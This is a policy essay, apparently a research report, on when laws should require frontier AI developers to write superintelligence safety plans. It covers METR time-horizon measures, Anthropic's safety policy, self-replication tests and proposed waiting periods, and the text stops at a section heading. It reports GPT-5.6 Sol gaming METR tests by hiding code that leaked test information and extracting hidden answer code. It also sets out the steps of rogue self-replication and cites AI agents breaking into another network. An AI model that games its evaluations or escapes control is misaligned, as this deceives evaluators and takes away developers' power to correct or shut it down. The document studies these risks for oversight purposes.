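Anthropic does not have to stop when it meets the threshold. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the commitment as a promise to pursue the relevant goals in the company's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety projects. Anthropic plans to record all its critical AI development work centrally and have AI search the records for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or models. It also plans ambitious security research and regular assessments of whether Claude's goals and habits are what they should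 be. It will report on its progress, and at least one outside expert will review the reports.

Anthropic had already finished some of this work when the determination came. One project was to become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company completed this project for its biological weapons filters on 6 October.

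The same policy contains far tougher recommendations for the industry as a whole. At this threshold, a developer should make a strong argument that even its most privileged insiders, including its chief executive, could not use its models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models have no dangerous goals. Since AI may by then have done much of the safety research, the argument should allow for the possibility that AI systems have tampered with the evidence.

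These recommendations come closer to a superintelligence safety plan than anything Anthropic must do on its own. They specify claims the developer has to support and address the central difficulty that people may rely on AI to check AI. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them unilaterally, because developers with weaker safeguards might overtake it. That is a good argument for a legal duty, which would bind its rivals as well.

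Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy imposed a stronger duty. If a model crossed the AI research threshold, the company had to make an "affirmative case" that identified the most immediate risks from models with misaligned goals and explained how it had dealt with them. Version 3.0 of the policy replaced this requirement about nine months before Anthropic declared the new threshold met.

The filings do contain one statement of limits. Anthropic does not currently expect to be able to let Claude design and build its successors safely without meaningful human oversight, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report. The company is considering policy changes to preserve human control. It has also warned that development could outpace its ability to create and test safeguards, which is the problem a safety plan would have to solve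 in advance.

### Safeguards that take two years

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) covers what should be in place before research speeds up. It draws on a two-day workshop where 20 people from universities, companies, governments and civil society in several countries agreed on two thresholds and on four safeguards that developers should have ready before reaching them.

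The group wanted two safeguards in place by the time AI agents do most of a developer's research and engineering:

- **Understanding.** People at the company thoroughly understand how it trains and tests its models and why it believes they are safe, even though AI does much of the work.
- **Control of compute.** The company can detect an AI agent that seriously misuses its computers, for example by starting a training run nobody authorised.

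The other two should be ready by the time AI agents can dramatically accelerate progress towards catastrophic capabilities:

- **Disclosure.** The company quickly tells its government about potentially catastrophic risks that come from AI-accelerated research, including risks from models it uses only internally.
- **Security.** The company can stop spies, employees and AI systems from stealing its critical software.

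Under the earlier threshold's definition, agents do most of the research when a laboratory would lose more productivity by giving them up than by laying off half its engineers and researchers. This is a good way to measure AI's contribution because it depends on what would happen without AI. A developer couldn't run the full experiment, but it could remove AI from randomly chosen teams for a week and measure how much less they achieved. That would be expensive and unpopular with researchers, but it would be better evidence than a Slack poll.

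The later threshold is much higher. Agents would need to be capable of reaching catastrophic capabilities quickly, for example within a year, using less than 100 times the compute of a leading developer's training run and only a handful of people with ordinary technical skills. Clymer and colleagues define catastrophic capabilities as enough to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. They think AI may never cross this threshold, because software improvements alone might be too slow or require too many resources.

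They call their thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action" because most of the safeguards would take more than two years to prepare, and a developer that began at the threshold would be far too late. In the compounding example, preparation would have to start more than a year before the first research step begins to allow two years before the danger. A duty to write a superintelligence plan has the same problem if the plan includes guarding the developer's weights against a foreign intelligence service, because those defences take years to build even if the developer can describe them in an afternoon.

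### When the plan should fall due

A doubling of AI progress is therefore a late trigger for starting to write the safety plan. The evidence from Anthropic also suggests that people will not anticipate it. Zvi notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, had expected only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year. If specialists can be that wrong, a legislature shouldn't count on a developer noticing in time.

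Measures of automation, despite their faults, could give an earlier warning. Anthropic's index rose from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months, a much larger change than in overall progress. A law could require a plan once AI leads, say, 10 percent of a developer's research, as judged by an outside evaluator using a fixed method. The exact figure would be somewhat arbitrary, and a company could reach it when AI led only routine work, but that false alarm would be tolerable if the only duty were to plan. Anthropic's policy suggests adding earlier thresholds that are easier to measure and carry lighter duties.

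The acceleration threshold would then become the point at which the developer must show that the plan is working. The "cannot rule out" rule from biology would help here as well. METR's October interval of 1.5 to 2.8 did not prove a doubling, but it did not rule one out, so the duty would have begun without an argument over whether the true figure was 1.9 or 2.

Legislators would have to fix the baseline in advance, because a developer that could choose the period, the benchmarks and the models to compare could have picked almost any figure between 1.1 and 2.9. It could also attribute the speed-up to better hiring rather than to AI. An evaluator would need the scores of unreleased models, records of how the company uses AI, and the right to report its verdict even when it must keep the evidence secret.

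The testing of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 shows why independent evaluation matters. According to *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, outside evaluators tested the model for biological and cyber risks and for deliberate underperformance, but not for self-improvement. Google has a similar weakness. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the latest changes to the company's framework but finds that it still relies on internal judgement, with limited outside accountability.

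Even a well-run trigger of this kind would cover one developer at a time. METR spent 11 weeks on Anthropic alone, in a year when AI was changing quickly. If research speeds up again, the assessment may be out of date by the time it is published, so evaluators would have to work at the company continuously. Amodei has committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of its employees, and he wants governments to require the same of its competitors.

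## Task length and autonomy: METR's time horizon and self-replication tests

METR's study of Anthropic relied on nonpublic company records, but METR also publishes a measure, the time horizon, that requires little more than access to the model. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50 or 80 percent, where length is the time the task takes a skilled human. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, has called METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

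A trigger based on the time horizon would be easy to state. A law could require a superintelligence plan from any developer whose model reaches a time horizon of, say, 16 hours. How well this would work depends on how METR measures the time horizon and how long models take to get from 16 hours to a dangerous level of capability.

### How METR builds a time horizon

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and explains the current method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The method has four steps.

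1. **Time humans.** METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the models. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so if one person took 1 hour and another took 4, the length is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks.
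2. **Run the model.** METR connects the model to a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and lets it work step by step, and adjusts the setup on a small practice set. The model then attempts each task in the main set six times. Software and human reviewers look for runs in which it cheated.
3. **Fit a curve.** Models usually do worse on longer tasks. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that falls from near 100 percent for very short tasks to near zero for very long ones.
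4. **Read off the horizon.** The 50 percent horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 50 percent, and the 80 percent horizon is the length at which it passes through 80.

The curve can be written as:

p(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ H)^k)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, H is the 50 percent horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 gives an 80 percent horizon of H ÷ 4^(1/k). With H = 16 hours and k = 1, the model would succeed on 94 percent of 1-hour tasks, 80 percent of 4-hour tasks, 50 percent of 16-hour tasks and 20 percent of 64-hour tasks. These values are illustrative but close to METR's results for Claude Mythos Preview, which had an 80 percent horizon of 4 hours according to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

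A 16-hour time horizon refers to tasks that would take a person 16 hours, though people often misread it as how long the model can work alone. Models usually finish a task several times faster than a person would. Sixteen separate 1-hour problems don't count as a 16-hour task. The person in the comparison is someone like a new hire or a freelancer, who has to learn the project first, and an experienced member of the team might need much less time.

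The 50 percent success rate is an average across tasks of similar length, and the rate on individual tasks varies widely. METR examined GPT-5 when its measured horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running a model repeatedly therefore helps less than the percentage suggests, because it fails some tasks every time.

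### From GPT-4 to Mythos Preview

In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks. These were some of the results:

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
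| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves, and the correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent. The table shows the uncorrected figures.

Newer models have much longer time horizons. A METR employee wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *i underestimated ai capabilities again* that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, though she didn't think people should take the number literally. In May, METR estimated Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. The increase from 3.5 minutes to 16 hours amounts to about eight doublings in just over three years.

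The time horizon's measured growth rate depends on the starting date. In the January data, the horizon doubled every 196.5 days since 2019, every 130.8 days since 2023, and every 88.6 days since 2024. The estimates also depend on the tasks. When METR changed its task set, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55 percent, while those of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35 and 57 percent. A law that sets a threshold in hours would also have to specify the version of the test.

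### How much warning a horizon gives

If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, the warning time is:

warning time = doubling time × log₂(danger horizon ÷ trigger horizon)

This is the formula for the cyber alert level, rearranged to solve for the warning instead of the margin. The logarithm is the number of doublings between the trigger and the danger.

Suppose the trigger is a time horizon of 16 hours and the danger begins at 167 hours, roughly a working month (2,000 hours a year ÷ 12). The time horizon would have to double about 3.4 times to get from one to the other (log₂ 10.4). If it doubles every 88.6 days, the trigger gives about 300 days of warning. A doubling time of four months, which is closer to several later estimates, gives 13.5 months, and one of 196.5 days gives about 665 days.

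Here is the same calculation for other triggers, all in months:

| Trigger horizon | Doubling every 88.6 days | Every 4 months | Every 196.5 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 15.7 | 21.5 | 34.8 |
| 8 hours | 12.8 | 17.5 | 28.3 |
| 16 hours | 9.9 | 13.5 | 21.8 |
| 40 hours | 6.0 | 8.2 | 13.3 |

The earlier examples used a lead time of 13 months, three for testing and ten for planning. A 16-hour trigger would give just enough warning for that if the horizon doubles every four months, but at the fastest rate the plan would be about three months late. Some of the safeguards need two years, and even a 4-hour trigger would give that much warning only at the slowest rate.

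Models have already met all but perhaps the last of these triggers. If a 16-hour trigger had started a duty on 8 May 2026, when METR published its figure for Mythos Preview, models would reach the 167-hour horizon in March 2027, June 2027 or March 2028, depending on which of the three rates held. At the fastest rate, a little over three months of warning would remain at the end of November 2026.

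### Which doubling time to use

The 88.6-day doubling time may be too short. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are all about equally hard for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rises with task length as METR assumes. Models could therefore extend their time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

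Models crossed the easy stretch around 2024, so some of the rapid growth measured since then may come from the tasks. A rough check is to measure growth only after that stretch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5 came out nine months apart, and the horizon rose from 60 to 320 minutes, or 2.4 doublings. At that rate of 3.7 months per doubling, a 16-hour trigger would give about 12.5 months of lead time. Two models with such wide intervals can't settle the doubling time, but about four months seems a better guess than three.

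Growth in time horizons could slow further. *METR Time Horizons* puts current growth at about 10x a year and predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable fraction of developers' compute spending. Presumably developers have gained a lot by expanding reinforcement learning from a small base, and they can't keep multiplying that spending once it is a large part of the budget.

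Time horizon growth could also speed up, as Anthropic's progress did in METR's study. If the first doubling took four months and each later one took 20 percent less time than the one before, a 16-hour trigger would give 10.5 months of warning instead of 13.5, and that would no longer be enough for testing and planning.

Specialists have underestimated the pace of progress before. On 14 January, the METR employee who wrote about Opus 4.6 made forecasts for the whole of 2026, and by the following month her software engineering forecasts already felt "much too conservative" to her. When legislators set the trigger, they should probably assume that time horizons double every three months, though the doubling time may turn out to be longer.

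### What horizon is dangerous?

The 167 hours are an assumption, and there is no agreed horizon at which danger begins. METR has, however, used time horizons in its own risk assessments. In its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from late 2025, METR estimated the 50 percent horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval of 75 to 350 minutes. It considered the dangers of automated AI research and of rogue replication, in which a model copies itself and keeps running outside anyone's control.

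METR judged the model low-risk on both counts. It had already concluded that further incremental development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to create either risk, and this model was an incremental improvement. Its time horizon was on trend, and METR found no change in its design or training that mattered for risk.

This reasoning is sensible as long as progress is smooth. But because it compares each model with the last one, it can show that the next model is probably safe without showing at what level of capability models become dangerous. Lawmakers need to know that level, or at least estimate it, to decide when a safety plan should be mandatory.

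The case for a working month is that research projects tend to take about that long. A system that could finish half of them could take over much of a junior researcher's work. Someone could reasonably choose a lower number, because a system could do damage with much less than a month of skilled work, or a higher one, because building a frontier model takes large teams many months. With doublings every four months, a 16-hour trigger would give only about five months of warning (1.3 doublings) if the danger began at 40 hours, and 28 months (seven doublings) if it began at 2,000 hours, a working year.

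The choice of danger horizon matters less than it seems. If two people disagree about it by a factor of two, their dates for when a developer should begin differ by only one doubling time, or three or four months.

The 50 percent point may be the wrong one, though. On the illustrative curve above, a model with a 16-hour horizon would already succeed on about 9 percent of month-long tasks. That rate would be too low to be useful for ordinary work, but it could be enough for a task that takes little effort to attempt and only has to succeed once.

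### Too few long tasks

A trigger at 16 hours would be at the limit of what METR's January test can measure. Of its 228 tasks, 31 take a person 8 hours or more. METR had timed people on only 5 of those, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates.

Timing people on longer tasks is expensive. Paying three experts $100 an hour to complete a single 167-hour task would cost about $50,000, and a good test needs dozens of tasks. The experts would also need a month or more, during which the models would improve. Evaluators will probably rely more and more on estimates of how long people would take.

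Uncertainty in how long tasks take people affects the estimated time horizons more than their doubling time. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons to allow for this uncertainty, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. Taking people's failed attempts into account raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

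If the trigger and the danger threshold are both measured on METR's scale, an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the warning time, because the formula uses only the ratio of the two. If the danger threshold is instead a month of real work at a company, the error does change the warning time. A factor of 2.3 would shift it by 1.2 doublings, or nearly five months if the horizon doubles every four months.

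The estimates are also statistically noisy. The interval for Opus 4.5 runs from under 3 hours to just over 12, a range of 2.1 doublings, or six months of progress at the fastest rate.

Changing the set of tasks can move the date even more. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies METR's time-horizon idea to WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. The doubling time of 4.8 months is similar to METR's, but the horizons are much longer, at 14.5 hours for GPT-5 and 37.7 hours for Opus 4.6. On those figures, models passed 16 hours between August and November 2025, about half a year before METR reported a model at that level.

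In November 2026 METR released an update with far longer tasks and some more open-ended ones, which may raise the ceiling on what METR can measure. But Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

METR also says that its published horizons are not a complete record of the most capable models, because it has limited capacity and sometimes skips a release. Its list of recent models without a horizon included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. An evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, which is short compared with the warning time, but a legal trigger would need someone to test every important model, preferably before release.

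### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with its standard scaffold (METR, 2026). METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the tests it had to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

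The horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated these runs:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval | 16-hour trigger | 167-hour danger line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Not met | Not reached |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Met | Not reached |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given | Met | Passed |

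With a 16-hour trigger, the developer would not have to produce a plan under the scoring rule that gives 11.3 hours, but under the rule that gives 270 hours, the plan would already be too late. The two estimates are 4.6 doublings apart, which is more than all the warning the trigger is meant to provide.

METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest put the model roughly level with Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos, while the highest was nearly seven full-time weeks of human work. METR used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not allow fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. That conclusion is probably right, but the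 time horizon measurement contributed little to it.

Counting cheating as failure makes sense when measuring whether a model can complete tasks as intended. But if the score is used as a safety trigger, a model that cheats more scores lower, even though finding a hole in a test environment takes skill and a model that looks for holes without permission is more worrying than one that doesn't. Counting cheating as success can overstate a model's ability, since stealing the answer to a 40-hour task may take no more skill than stealing the answer to a 2-hour one.

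Legislators could avoid the argument by basing a planning duty on the top of the interval under the standard rule. For GPT-5.6 Sol that was 40 hours, so a duty with a 16-hour threshold would have applied because nobody could rule out a horizon that long. Heavy cheating could also be a reason for a duty, whatever the horizon.

Another weakness of the evaluation as legal evidence is that METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish the post. METR says that it changed none of its conclusions, but that the public shouldn't regard the evaluation as formal oversight because OpenAI could have blocked any conclusion that depended on non-public information.

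### Are software tasks a good guide to autonomy?

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, and a program can check the answers. Most jobs are messier, and METR found early on that models do worse on messy tasks. It also found that models do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks whether it passes.

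METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the same approach to other kinds of work, including self-driving and using a computer through its screen, with weaker data than for software. Horizons grew exponentially there too, but from very different levels, and METR expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. "A 16-hour model" therefore means a model that can complete 16-hour tasks of a particular kind.

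Naam argues that the benchmark is misleading even within software. OpenAI and Google have both published how often their own staff's requests to AI succeed, by length of task. At an 80 percent success rate, he finds a horizon of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward from the company's own to allow for unclear requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's benchmark are 41 times Google's figure and 33 times OpenAI's. He adds that the gap at OpenAI grew between June and October.

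Part of this gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, while an expert who already knows it might be up to ten times faster. The messiness of real work would then account for the remaining factor of three or four. A constant gap of 33x is about five doublings, so if both horizons doubled every four months, real work would reach the same horizon about 20 months later. For a safety plan, that is only a delay. A widening gap would be better news, because real autonomy would be growing more slowly than the benchmark.

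The technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that, by OpenAI's newest figures, the company's agents complete 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person 2 to 4 hours, up from 23 percent in March. On tasks of 4 to 8 hours, they went from 13 to 35 percent. The agents therefore did better on the longer tasks in the autumn than on tasks half as long in March. Taken at face value, this means the length of task they could complete 23 percent of the time more than doubled within about eight months. OpenAI cautions that staff may have changed what they ask for as the models improved, so the true gain could be larger or smaller.

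The same data show that the agents' success varied widely by type of task. They succeeded in 79 percent of cases at monitoring training runs and 72 percent at answering technical questions, but only 29 percent at building environments for training and testing models and 25 percent at writing code for the systems that run them. A single time horizon averages over these differences. An AI research project needs every part to work, so the weakest part may limit how much of the project a model can do alone.

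Other recent tests found similar limits. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that scored highest on Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models in METR's November update had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

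According to MIT Technology Review, as relayed by Newsroom America, reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check each answer. It is much harder to use where success is vague or slow to confirm, such as in choosing a new research direction. If that remains true, models could have very long time horizons on checkable tasks and still need people to decide what to work on.

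The time horizon therefore probably overstates how independently a model can work. That is acceptable in a trigger for planning, but the horizon would be a poor basis for stopping development. Software and machine learning are also the skills that matter most for automated AI research, so testing only those skills is less of a problem for a superintelligence plan than for predicting job losses.

If METR runs out of long enough tasks, evaluators could estimate horizons from other benchmarks. Naam describes a rule of thumb by which five points on Epoch's index correspond to one doubling of the 80 percent horizon. iXBT reports that the index has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024 on Epoch's figures and by 16.4 a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's. At those rates, the horizon would double about every 130 or 111 days, or roughly every four months. Naam also cites Benjamin Todd, founder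 of the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, who used Anthropic's version of the index to estimate that today's best models have horizons of 30 to 40 hours. If horizons double every four months, the best models would reach 167 hours in 8 to 10 months. But the rule comes from models that METR could still measure, and nobody knows whether it holds for longer tasks.

### Self-replication as a milestone

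Autonomy can also mean the ability to operate without a developer. If a model could copy itself to computers it controls, pay for them and keep running, the people who trained it could no longer correct it, retrain it or turn it off. METR considers this scenario, called rogue replication, in its reports. OpenAI's 2025 framework lists autonomous replication and long-range autonomy among its research categories, which have no High or Critical thresholds.

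In 2025, the UK's AISI built a test called RepliBench that breaks self-replication into parts. To replicate, a model would have to obtain money and computing power, copy its weights out of the developer's systems, install itself on new machines, and stay there for a long time without anyone removing it. RepliBench covers these abilities with 20 families of tasks, many with easier and harder versions. The tasks use simulated services and other stand-ins, so a test can't accidentally release a working copy of the model.

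Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best model AISI had tested when it published the benchmark. It had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 task families, and on 9 of them for the hardest versions. Models could already rent servers from cloud companies and steal weights from poorly protected systems, but they struggled to pass the identity checks that banks and cloud companies use and to set up copies that would last.

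Allowing ten attempts is a generous standard. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds only 6.7 percent of the time has an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten (1 − 0.933^10 ≈ 0.5). That may be the right standard for theft, where one success is enough, but it is less suitable for tasks where the first failure locks the account.

AISI later reported that success on its self-replication tests had risen from under 5 percent in 2023 to over 60 percent in 2025. A trigger set anywhere between those figures would have fired before most people expected it. But a model that passes 60 percent of the tests has a much lower chance than that of replicating. If it had to get through four stages in a row, with a 60 percent chance at each, it would succeed only 13 percent of the time (0.6^4), and a real attempt has many more steps.

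Replicating in the outside world is also harder than in the test, for reasons the scores don't measure. A bank can freeze a suspicious account, a cloud company can shut down a customer, and the developer can notice a huge file leaving its network. Each failure gives defenders a chance to notice the attempt. The weights of a frontier model are very large, and running them takes scarce, expensive chips, so a copy would need a steady income to keep going. The ability to replicate is also no evidence that a model would try.

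This is only partly reassuring. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they broke out of one network and into another, which is one of the hardest things a replicating model would have to do, although they did not replicate. Replication could also be easier for a small model that runs on ordinary hardware, or for one with a human accomplice who passes the identity checks.

If self-replication were a trigger, its individual steps would be easy to measure. For example, a model either copies a file or doesn't. Testing the whole process is harder, because nobody can safely release a model onto the internet to see whether it survives. Evaluators would therefore have to agree on how realistic a simulation must be. A reasonable compromise would be to run the model through every stage in a simulated network with active defenders and require the copy to stay online for a fixed period, such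 as a week.

How much warning a self-replication test gives depends on the level of success that triggers the plan. Success on separate parts of the task came early enough to start a plan, and leading models had reached that level by 2025. Success on the full task would come too late to write one, because the developer could no longer be sure of turning its model off. Any superintelligence plan would need the option of stopping at steps where its evidence fell short.

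## Three American proposals of 2026: a waiting period, a harm test and a ban

Three American proposals from 2026 would give developers a legal reason to stop or slow down, and each would apply at a different point. None was law at the start of December 2026.

| Proposal | What sets it off | What follows | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's waiting period | A developer finishes a model that advances the frontier | For 60 to 90 days, the model can't help build later ones | Outlined in an essay of 30 November |
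| Anthropic's draft AEGIS Act | An imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of over $1 billion in damage | The Commerce Department asks a judge to suspend the model | Private draft |
| Sanders and Casar's ban | Training above 10^25 operations, certain dangerous abilities, or superintelligence itself | A pause and then federal approval for advanced AI; a permanent ban on superintelligence | In committee in both chambers |

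### Amodei's five principles

Amodei doesn't want AI development to stop. In his November essay, Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. He wants them to go more slowly instead. His outline for a law, as Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarizes it, would cover only frontier developers and has five parts:

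1. Developers would assess a new frontier model's risks whenever they began to train it or use it internally, as well as when they released it.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block a release, a training run or an internal use.
3. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's.
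4. A much more capable model would have to wait before it could help build later ones.
5. An agency would set capability thresholds and could block a model that passed one without a matching improvement in safety.

The risk assessments are the closest of the five to a planning duty because they would begin before a model exists. Zvi supports them but doesn't see how to write the requirement so that a reluctant company couldn't easily game it. He points out that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for California's SB 53 separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and he regards the policy as the real one. A company could likewise write one superintelligence plan for the regulator and another for its staff to follow.

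### What a waiting period does

The waiting period targets full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successor without people. Amodei thinks AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor because it would keep self-improvement from accelerating out of control and give people time to study a model before it helps build the next one. The first wait would last 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend it. Safety work would be exempt.

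In the earlier example of compounding research, a dangerous model is four steps away, and each step would take 6 months at the initial speed. Because each step doubles the speed of the next, developers reach the dangerous model after 11.25 months.

Now suppose each new model must wait 90 days, or about 3 months, while its predecessor continues the research. The first new model is ready at month 6 but can't help until month 9. By then the researchers have done half of the second step at the old speed. With the new model's help, the other half takes 1.5 months, so the second step ends at month 10.5 instead of month 9. The same calculation for the remaining steps puts the danger at month 15.

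| Waiting period | Danger arrives | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.25 months | None |
| 14 days | 11.95 months | 0.7 months |
| 60 days | 14 months | 2.75 months |
| 90 days | 15 months | 3.75 months |

A longer chain of steps shows why Amodei compared the wait to a control rod. Without a wait, each step takes half as long as the one before, so any number of steps would fit into 12 months (6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 and so on). A 90-day wait prevents this because a model can't contribute to research until 90 days after it is finished. The speed of research then depends entirely on models that people have had three months to examine.

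If research got harder as fast as AI sped it up, there would be no runaway to prevent. A 90-day wait would still stretch the four steps from 24 months to 28.5, delaying useful models along with dangerous ones.

Unlike the triggers discussed so far, the waiting period doesn't require anyone to define how capable a model must be to be dangerous. A regulator only has to know whether the rule covers a new model and what its developer is using it for. Each covered model starts a new wait, so legislators don't have to guess which one will be dangerous.

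The waiting period would also help with planning, if someone tests the model during the wait. When the first new model is finished at month 6, the danger would be 9 months away instead of 5.25. That is still a month too short for a 10-month plan, so the developer would have to start the plan before its first wait. A regulator who watched only the measured pace of research would gain very little, because the pace wouldn't double until the model went to work at month 9, only 6 months before the danger.

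A sensible law might therefore require developers to write a plan early and revise it during each waiting period. The agency could extend the period if the revised plan didn't explain how the developer would supervise the new model's work on its successor.

### Anthropic's 14 days

Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait for itself. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on the capabilities of future ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Amodei may lengthen the period, and that he thinks even a limited delay stops a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation. In the example above, 14 days would delay the danger by about three weeks. The rule is more useful for testing the procedure than for slowing AI development, and Amodei presents Anthropic's voluntary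 measures as experiments.

A trial should show how hard the rule is to apply, starting with deciding which models count, which Anthropic does at present. A developer that wanted to avoid the wait could improve its model in small steps, each about 7 percent better than the last on some agreed scale. No step would look like a great advance, but the tenth model would be twice as good as the starting one (1.072^10 ≈ 2). A law could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that went through a full wait. It would also have to cover a model that its developer uses during months of training, because the developer could claim that the wait hadn't begun.

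The exemption for safety work is harder to define. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic itself draws the line between capabilities research and safety research. That line is often blurred, since teaching a model to follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and more useful as a research assistant. The exemption is still worth having, because a rule without it would keep the best available model out of safety research, where it is most needed. An outside evaluator could read the records of what the model did during the waiting period, and a law could treat doubtful projects as capabilities research.

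Tech Trenches has a similar complaint about Anthropic's other delay. The company postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, by at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date, and the company itself will decide when that work is good enough to go ahead. Anthropic had also told investors on 26 October that it had put off such a run for more than a month. Tech Trenches doesn't doubt that the company delayed something, because a false statement in a stock market filing carries legal risk. But a legal waiting period would need dates that outsiders could check.

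### Objections from the industry

Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, called Amodei's essay the smartest version of a very dangerous idea. According to Freedom Bunker, he argues that the regulator would be a single point of failure because Amodei discusses aligning AI at length but never discusses how to align the officials who could switch it off. Le Pogam also expects that regulating companies with large legal teams would let them write the rules and keep newcomers out.

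His first point is a stronger objection to the capability thresholds than to the waiting period. Amodei proposes no values for the thresholds, so an agency would have to choose them and then judge how much safety each one required. A fixed number of days leaves officials less to decide, although they could still abuse the power to extend it. As for newcomers, the law would exempt small companies, and a start-up would have to wait only once it had trained a frontier model.

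Another objection is that rivals won't wait. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Amodei calls Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that alone waited 90 days with every model could therefore soon lose its lead. A law would solve this problem among American companies, but not with China. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. The 90-day rule used up 3.75 months in the example, so the United States could probably keep the rule for a few generations of models, but keeping it indefinitely would be harder without an agreement with China.

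### The AEGIS Act's harm test

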